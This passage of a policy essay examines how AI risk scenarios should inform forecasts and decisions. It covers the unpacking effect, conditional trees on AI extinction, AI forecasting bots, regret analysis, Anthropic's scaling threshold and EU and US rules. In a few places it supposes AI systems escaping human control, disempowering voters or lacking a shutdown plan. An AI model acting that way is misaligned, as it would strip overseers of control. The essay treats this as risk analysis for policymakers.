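The strongest evidence against scenarios comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about twenty years scoring political experts' predictions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had experts imagine in detail how Canada might break up and how Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent, according to Econlib (2006). The experts also raised the odds of events that never happened, so their forecasts became less accurate.

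The experts who did worst were those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. But a fox who knew a lot about Canada could think of a believable route to almost any outcome, while hedgehogs tended to dismiss odd outcomes.

The cause is the unpacking effect, in which people judge an outcome more likely when it is described in parts than when it is described as a whole. A person might put the chance that Canada breaks up at 5 percent. Asked separately about break-ups that start in Quebec, in Alberta and on the Atlantic coast, the same person might give each 3 percent, or 9 percent in total. Each part brings to mind reasons that the general question did not, and people find it hard to keep the other paths in mind while they picture one. The conjunction fallacy is a related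 mistake, in which people judge a single detailed story more likely than one part of it alone.

LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, adds that the effect was larger for experts than for non-specialists, and larger for scenarios of change than for those where things stayed the same. Adding detail also made the effect worse. This is worrying for AI scenarios, which are usually detailed accounts of enormous changes, written by experts.

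### Correcting the total

Suppose a planner considers four futures for office jobs in one country by 2030. Exactly one of them must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100 percent. The planner estimates the probabilities, writes a story about each future and then estimates them again. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Office jobs by 2030 | First estimate (%) | After writing the stories (%) | Divided by 1.5 (%) |
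|---|---|---|---|
| Fall by more than 20 percent | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Fall by 5 to 20 percent | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| Change by less than 5 percent | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Rise by 5 percent or more | 15 | 25 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 100 |

The simplest correction is to divide every probability by the total, here 1.5. The probabilities then add up to 100 percent, but they are still biased, because the chance of a very large fall has doubled from 10 to 20 percent although the planner has learned nothing new about the labour market. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock pointed out the error, foxes tended to make a similar correction and keep the relative odds from the exercise, while hedgehogs tended to return to their first estimates.

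A better correction is to start with the total probability and divide it among the scenarios. The planner first estimates the chance that office employment rises or falls by at least 5 percent, partly by checking how often that has happened over similar periods. If that chance is 50 percent, 70 percent of such changes would be falls, and 30 percent of those falls would exceed 20 percent, then the chance of a very large fall is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 10.5 percent. The scenarios' probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 percent, because each step only divides the probability from the step before.

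The planner can then compare this estimate with those made after writing the stories. The higher figure may be right, since people can also underestimate an outcome's probability when they forget some of the ways it could happen. A story is a good reason to raise the probability if it revealed a cause the planner had overlooked, but not merely because it is vivid.

### Scenarios with a warning attached

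Tetlock later took part in a much larger test, in which scenarios did improve accuracy. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training course took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011, and the researchers scored their answers on 85 questions in the first year.

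Mellers and colleagues found that both scenario training and probability training modestly improved people's forecasts, and that probability training helped more. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. In the first week of a question, forecasters working alone averaged 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle weeks, this group averaged 0.40 with or without scenario training, and 0.36 with probability training.

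This doesn't contradict Tetlock's earlier finding, because the training taught people to imagine more futures but also warned them not to overpredict change or give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Nobody in the tournament was taught to imagine more futures without also getting the warnings, so it is unclear which part helped. The comparison with probability training suggests that people who want accurate forecasts should spend their first 45 minutes on past frequencies.

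### Does any of this apply to AI?

The unpacking effect probably applies to forecasts about AI too, since it doesn't depend on the subject, but whether it makes them worse is less clear. Canada did not break up, so anyone who had raised the odds of a break-up became less accurate. In the example about office jobs, the corrected figures in the last column would also score worse than the first estimates if little changed, with a Brier score of 0.60 instead of 0.35. But if jobs fell by more than 20 percent, they would score better, at 0.87 instead of 1.15. Most forecasters have underestimated AI's progress so far, so an exercise that led them to expect more change might have improved their forecasts, even if it did so for a bad reason.

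There is also some evidence about long-range forecasts, but it comes from world politics, a very different field. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would get nuclear weapons and which borders would move. They chose these subjects because these rarely change and have known causes, which gives forecasters a fair chance over 25 years. Accuracy still declined with time, and it declined faster on the topics where experts had no advantage even over shorter periods. AI changes quickly and has no comparable record, so AI experts may have less of an advantage than nuclear weapons experts had.

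The findings about managers apply best to similar tasks. An official choosing between a fixed AI contract and a flexible one faces much the same choice as the transport experts, and might well lean towards flexibility after reading several scenarios. Estimating the chance that AI escapes human control is a different kind of task, and results from a port or a business game provide little evidence about it. A proper test would randomly assign officials to read either the UK scenario set, a single dated storyline, or the same evidence without a story, then score their forecasts a year later.

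### Turning scenarios into questions

Scenario planners and forecasters used to work largely apart. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes scenarios as a source of what Herman Kahn called "ersatz experience" of situations with no precedent. That autumn, Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining the two methods in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *A Better Crystal Ball*. Planners would write long-term scenarios, then derive short-term questions whose answers would show which scenario the world was moving towards. Forecasts on those questions would give some warning before the answers were known.

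RAND and Metaculus have since turned this into a five-step procedure, described in Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. A team agrees on the topic, then breaks its scenarios into driving forces and observable signs, which become forecasting questions. It arranges the questions on a map, feeds the forecasts back into the scenarios and briefs policymakers before starting again. If a question has a surprising answer, the team reconsiders the assumptions behind the scenario. The method is still exploratory, but the feedback step would address a weakness of published scenarios, whose writers can leave a failed assumption in place for years.

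Any scenario could produce hundreds of questions, so planners need a way to choose among them. A question is useful if its answer would probably change the final estimate by a lot. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI causes a nationwide power cut by 2035, and is considering three questions about the next two years. The figures are again invented.

| Question | Chance of yes (%) | Final estimate if yes (%) | Final estimate if no (%) | Average change (points) |
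|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI break into a grid operator's test network? | 50 | 16 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Will AI cut off power to a whole city? | 1 | 60 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| Will grid operators use more AI than today? | 90 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

The average change is each possible change multiplied by its probability, then added together. For the first question, that is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 points. A blackout in a city would change the planner's mind much more than a successful test, but it is so unlikely that the planner will probably learn almost nothing from the question. The third question is nearly settled already. A measure that gives extra weight to large changes would rank the city question higher, so planners who care most about early warning of a disaster might still keep it.

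As in cross-impact analysis, the figures in each row must be consistent, so the two possible final estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10 percent (for the first question, 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 10).

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute applied this approach to the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance of extinction, then named earlier events that would change the estimate and said by how much. Their answers form a conditional tree, a diagram showing how each event would raise or lower the chance of extinction.

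The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. One question about AI disempowering people lists thresholds such as AI systems preventing at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or did not happen. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how much of the uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove on average.

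They compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths without an effective response. Its answer would remove only about 6 percent of the uncertainty, which shows how hard the problem is, but the best of the popular questions would remove less than 0.3 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because their users often choose questions about events that matter in themselves.

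The sample was small, with only eight people, and they spent no more than a minute on each question. They also reported how they would change their minds, which may differ from what they do when the event happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as answers become known from 2030 onward.

No single list of questions will suit everyone. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that sceptics would change their minds mainly after real demonstrations of dangerous AI, while people already worried cared more about progress in making AI do what its developers intend. If a government tracked only one group's questions, its signposts could change without persuading advisers who share the other group's views. The interviews also took a great deal of work, which is one reason to be interested in forecasters that require less.

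### AI forecasters

Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2025 the professionals beat the best bots by 20 points per question. A year later the gap was 1.25 points, and in summer 2026 it was 0.26, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though that doesn't prove the two teams are equally good. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

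In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) noted in August that a bot was leading the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. AFP later reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in September, the first time an AI system had won. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but a year earlier he had argued that they could not compete with the best human forecasters.

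The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion using a different test. Good Judgment, a company known for its superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared current AI with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges this weakness and has planned a new round with human forecasters for this autumn. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, where both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

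Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) describes how Metaculus instructs its own bots to write a short scenario of how each answer could come about, then reminds them that the world usually changes slowly. This resembles the training Mellers and colleagues gave people, but Metaculus gave all these bots the same instructions, so it cannot tell whether the scenarios helped.

Automated forecasts could make it practical to keep scenarios up to date. A set of five scenarios with 20 signposts each would need 5,200 forecasts a year if planners updated every signpost weekly. At 15 minutes each, these would take a professional 1,300 hours, but bots could produce them automatically. Parts of such a system already exist. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes software that turns research papers into forecasting questions and estimates the answers. Bright Line Watch's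 *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents AI forecasts and their reasoning alongside those of experts and Metaculus users, so readers can see where they disagree. Planners could also use bots to make the conditional estimates that eight superforecasters had to rush, and check automatically that the totals make sense.

The bots' track record comes from questions that were settled within months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A conditional tree also requires estimates of an event's effects decades later. If a bot puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, even a long run of correct forecasts about car deliveries can't show whether the figure should be 12 percent or 2 percent.

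## How should scenarios guide decisions when nobody knows their odds?

Officials have to choose policies and set budgets now, before forecasters agree whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 12 percent or 2 percent. They can use scenarios to stress-test a policy by working out how it would fare in each one and noting where it fails.

Officials could stress-test retraining grants for office workers against the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. In the modest and substantial scenarios, the grants would probably help, because people who lose their jobs can move into other work. In the extreme scenario, AI creates almost no new knowledge tasks for people, so many would train for jobs that don't exist. The grants therefore depend on new jobs appearing. Knowing this, officials can look for a policy that doesn't need this assumption, or keep the grants and prepare a backup in case those jobs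 don't appear.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes an exercise of this kind. In July 2026 the organisation and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international bodies to Washington. They looked for actions worth starting in either of two scenarios for 2030, "Slow" and "Fast". Participants in the American discussions generally wanted more training in both scenarios. Those discussing other countries more often thought training suited the slow scenario, and leaned towards public investment and social protection in the fast one. One popular American proposal was to expand existing programmes such as Medicare, because a government might not have time to set up new ones if jobs disappeared quickly.

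The participants voted on the proposals, so the results show which ones they supported but not whether those would work. Many also doubted that their proposals were large enough for the fast scenario. A stricter test would have defined failure in advance, for example as more than a tenth of displaced workers having no income after six months.

### Choosing the smallest regret

Most policies fail in some scenario, so officials also need a way to compare failures. One way is to calculate each policy's regret in each scenario, which is the gap between its result and the result of the best policy for that scenario. The table compares three policies on job loss, with regret in brackets. The payoffs are invented and are net benefits in billions of dollars a year, compared with doing nothing.

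| Policy | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining grants | 10 (0) | 20 (10) | 20 (80) | 80 |
| Longer unemployment benefits | 0 (10) | 30 (0) | 60 (40) | 40 |
| Payments to every adult | −40 (50) | 10 (20) | 100 (0) | 50 |

In the extreme scenario, for example, payments to every adult are worth 100 and retraining only 20, so the regret for retraining is 80. Longer benefits have the lowest maximum regret, 40, so an official who follows this rule would choose them without estimating any odds. A more cautious rule is to choose the policy with the highest minimum value, which would be retraining, since it is never worth less than 10.

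Rough probabilities can change the choice. Suppose an official gives the modest scenario a 65 percent chance, the substantial one 30 percent and the extreme one 5 percent. The expected benefit of retraining is 0.65 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 13.5. The same calculation gives 12 for longer benefits and −18 for universal payments, so retraining is now slightly ahead.

The official doesn't need exact odds, though. If the chance of the substantial scenario stays at 30 percent, longer benefits are the best choice whenever the chance of the extreme scenario is between 8 and 42.5 percent. Two advisers who put that chance at 10 and 40 percent should therefore recommend the same policy. They only need to settle their disagreement if one of their estimates falls outside the range.

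The regret rule's choice can depend on options nobody wants, which is a serious weakness. Suppose someone adds a much larger universal payment to the list, with payoffs of −100, −20 and 120. Its worst regret is 110, so it loses. But it raises the best result in the extreme scenario from 100 to 120, which increases the worst regret of longer benefits to 60. The original universal payment still has a worst regret of 50, so it now wins, although neither policy has changed. The rule also gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the most extreme scenario. Officials should therefore check whether small changes to the list would change their choice before relying on it.

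### Testing a plan in thousands of futures

Three scenarios can miss the combination of conditions that would ruin a plan. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making to search for such combinations. Analysts test a plan by running a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, as RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains. They compare the futures in which the plan works with those in which it fails, and use the comparison to improve the plan.

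An early study by Lempert's group compared a carbon tax with a combination of the tax and subsidies for clean technology. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly firms learn about new technology from one another. The researchers chose 1,611 sets of values that all reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but gave very different emissions by the middle of this century. The tax alone did better only where clean technology spread easily or climate damage was small, and even there the combination did almost as well. The researchers then had a computer search the inputs they had not yet examined for a plausible future that contradicted this result, and it found none.

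The same method could test the retraining grants. Suppose the grants fail in 2,000 of 10,000 simulated futures. A search program might find that 1,800 of those failures occur among the 2,250 futures in which firms adopt AI quickly and few new office jobs appear. Those two conditions would be present in 90 percent of the failures, and the grants would fail in 80 percent of the futures that met them. The officials would then have a scenario based on conditions in which their plan usually failed in the simulations, instead of one that somebody imagined.

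Analysts choose the 10,000 futures to cover a wide range of possibilities, not in proportion to how likely they are. Failure in 20 percent of those futures therefore doesn't mean the grants have a 20 percent chance of failing.

Few people seem to have applied the full method to AI. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) says RAND uses it in areas such as water, energy and coastal protection. *Rebooting AI Governance* proposed using methods of this family for AI, and Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies need the same kind of testing, but neither provides a set of simulations. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, says its author had not seen any computational work of this kind in AI governance.

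Korinek and colleagues' job model would be a reasonable place to start. Trying every combination of ten values for each of its six groups of assumptions would take a million runs, but none would show how the grants would fare in a recession, because the model leaves recessions out. The LessWrong proposal raises the related danger that several think tanks' plans could all fail in the same way if they were tested on versions of the same model.

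### Agreeing in advance when to change course

A government can change its policy as conditions change. It can watch for a signpost and agree on a threshold, the level at which a prepared response begins. For example, it could offer retraining grants now and build a payment system, then start universal payments if office employment falls by 5 percent within a year.

Suppose this flexible plan has payoffs of 8, 25 and 75 in the three scenarios. Its worst regret is 25, lower than that of any policy in the table. But if the employment figures arrive late and the payoff in the extreme scenario drops to 45, the worst regret rises to 55, and the government would have done better to choose longer benefits, or even universal payments, from the start.

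A signpost that gives early warning will often give false alarms too. Suppose it appears in 90 percent of extreme futures and 10 percent of all others, and the official still gives the extreme scenario a 5 percent chance. Once the signpost appears, that chance rises to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or 32 percent, so about two alarms in three would be false. The alarm is still worth acting on, because with the payoffs in the table, it changes the official's best choice from retraining to longer benefits, though it would not justify universal payments.

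False alarms cost money, and Mengesha points out that they also damage trust in the system and create pressure to relax standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. Secrecy can also delay warnings. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* notes that if governments and companies hide what they know for as long as possible, a signpost may appear only when it is already time to act.

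At the Washington workshop, some groups wanted triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that a trigger would fail, and it is a reason to pass one into law while the cost still looks remote.

### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies already use thresholds. Anthropic's are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework it introduced in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

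On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold. It based this decision "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

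Acting on expectations makes sense when measurements lag behind events. If AI doubles the pace of research, a company that waits for proof will have worked at the faster pace for months before the proof arrives. By then it might have trained its next model without the precautions that reaching the threshold was supposed to trigger.

But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic declared the threshold met, but another company could use the same freedom to declare late, and no test result would prove it wrong. Even observed thresholds can be hard to judge. For example, METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

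A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy. Anthropic lists three new versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Revisions can correct a badly drawn threshold, but they can also move one that a company is about to reach. A practical safeguard would be to set two thresholds, one for measured progress and one for expected progress, and act when either is met. The company could then act early on its own judgement, but would still have to act once measured progress reached its threshold.

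Mengesha's more ambitious proposal is a public registry of responses to scenarios. A public authority would publish a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then spot gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to shut down a system. Organisations might also put up money they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

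Nobody has tried such a registry for AI. Companies would have reason to resist it, because vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. But it would address the lack of a shutdown plan that players noticed in RAND's Robot Insurgency game.

### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Under its Measure 2.2, companies that sign "will develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each systemic risk they identify. A systemic risk is, roughly, a large-scale risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. Companies that sign must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological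 and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The company uses the scenarios to model how the harm could come about, much like the causal chains described earlier, and then estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The company also has to define measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then has to estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its assessment.

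The Commission's AI Office checks this through a report, which it receives by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The report must include the results of the risk modelling and explain why the company considers the risks acceptable. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions are in effect signposts, because the company has to update the report if one of them occurs. For its most capable models, a company normally has to update the report at least every six months.

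The duty may be less strict in practice than on paper. The code sets no minimum number of scenarios and lets the company decide how detailed they should be. The AI Office doesn't have to approve them before a launch, and the public may see only a summary. In a statement published with the code, the people who led the chapter's drafting warned that at the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended that the office set up a foresight unit.

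Companies may decline to sign the code and show another way that they comply with the law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In either case, the Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls since 2 August 2026.

American rules require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not separately require developers to write scenarios, so a developer could comply by testing its models against a list of dangerous capabilities without describing how any harm would unfold.

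The US National Institute of Standards and Technology takes a broader approach. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, it asks organisations of any size to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify. This works well for a harm with a track record, such as errors in a hiring tool. Under deep uncertainty, however, a company could guess the likelihood and appear to have met the request. The European code has the same weakness, but companies must at least explain their assumptions to a regulator.

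All three would be of limited use to an official worried about job losses. California defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries or property damage from a single incident, which excludes a gradual loss of work. The European code mentions economic security as an example of what companies should consider, but job loss is not one of the four risks they must assess. The American framework is broad enough to include job loss, but it is voluntary.

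### Preparing to recover instead of predicting

Some researchers think societies should put more effort into withstanding harm than into foreseeing its exact form. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think societies can rely only on making models safe or keeping them away from dangerous people. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, which would leave some time to adapt.

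Testing software before release may not be enough. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Nurses who still checked patients themselves could have caught many of the missed cases, even if nobody had foreseen why the software would fail.

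Resilience can also help against causes nobody has thought of. Suppose ten different events could each cut off a city's power. Each has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year, and all would do the same damage. If planners foresee three of these events and prevent them completely, expected damage falls by 30 percent. Backup generators that halve the damage from a power cut, whatever its cause, reduce expected damage by 50 percent.

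Planners who build resilience still need some idea of what they are preparing for, since generators won't help a hospital whose patient records have been stolen. Kapoor and colleagues themselves plan to run regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of its effects. Resilience can also decline without anyone deciding to reduce it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. An operator that dismisses the staff who could run a system by hand loses its backup, as the officials did in Clarke and Whittlestone's story about automated policing.

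Critics reply that societies cannot recover from every harm. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the earlier essay, oliviahelens argues that AI safety and governance are urgent because AI may not behave like earlier technologies. The European Commission tells companies to consider whether a risk would be difficult or impossible to reverse. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, or a regime used AI to make itself impossible to remove, emergency planning would not restore the earlier situation. Mengesha, who also wants more resilience, accepts that prevention remains the better investment against threats to human existence, and notes that societies can't safely learn by trial and error when failures are severe and fast.

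The reply is convincing for irreversible harms, but people disagree about which harms are irreversible. Kapoor and colleagues' view fits most of the harms in the incident databases, such as fraud and faulty software, much better than loss of control. It also fits job losses fairly well, though a worker who spends five years unemployed may never fully recover.

Irreversible harms create a problem for the regret rule too. If a scenario contains a large enough catastrophe, the rule will favour almost any policy that prevents it, whatever the policy costs and however unlikely the catastrophe is. To avoid this, officials need at least a rough idea of the odds, and they can start by calculating a break-even point. Suppose a safety measure costs 5 billion dollars a year and guards against a loss of 10,000 billion. It is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by more than 5 ÷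 10,000, or 0.05 percentage points. Advisers can then debate whether the measure lowers the risk by that much, which is easier than agreeing on the total risk. This calculation can't settle how much to spend on preventing human extinction, because people disagree about how to value that loss.

Some measures make sense to people on both sides. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping as many long-term options open as possible. One way to keep options open is to start with steps that can be reversed. For example, a company that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can offer it through its own website for six months before letting anyone download it. The delay may lose the company some customers if the model proves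 safe, but it lets the company switch the model off if it doesn't.
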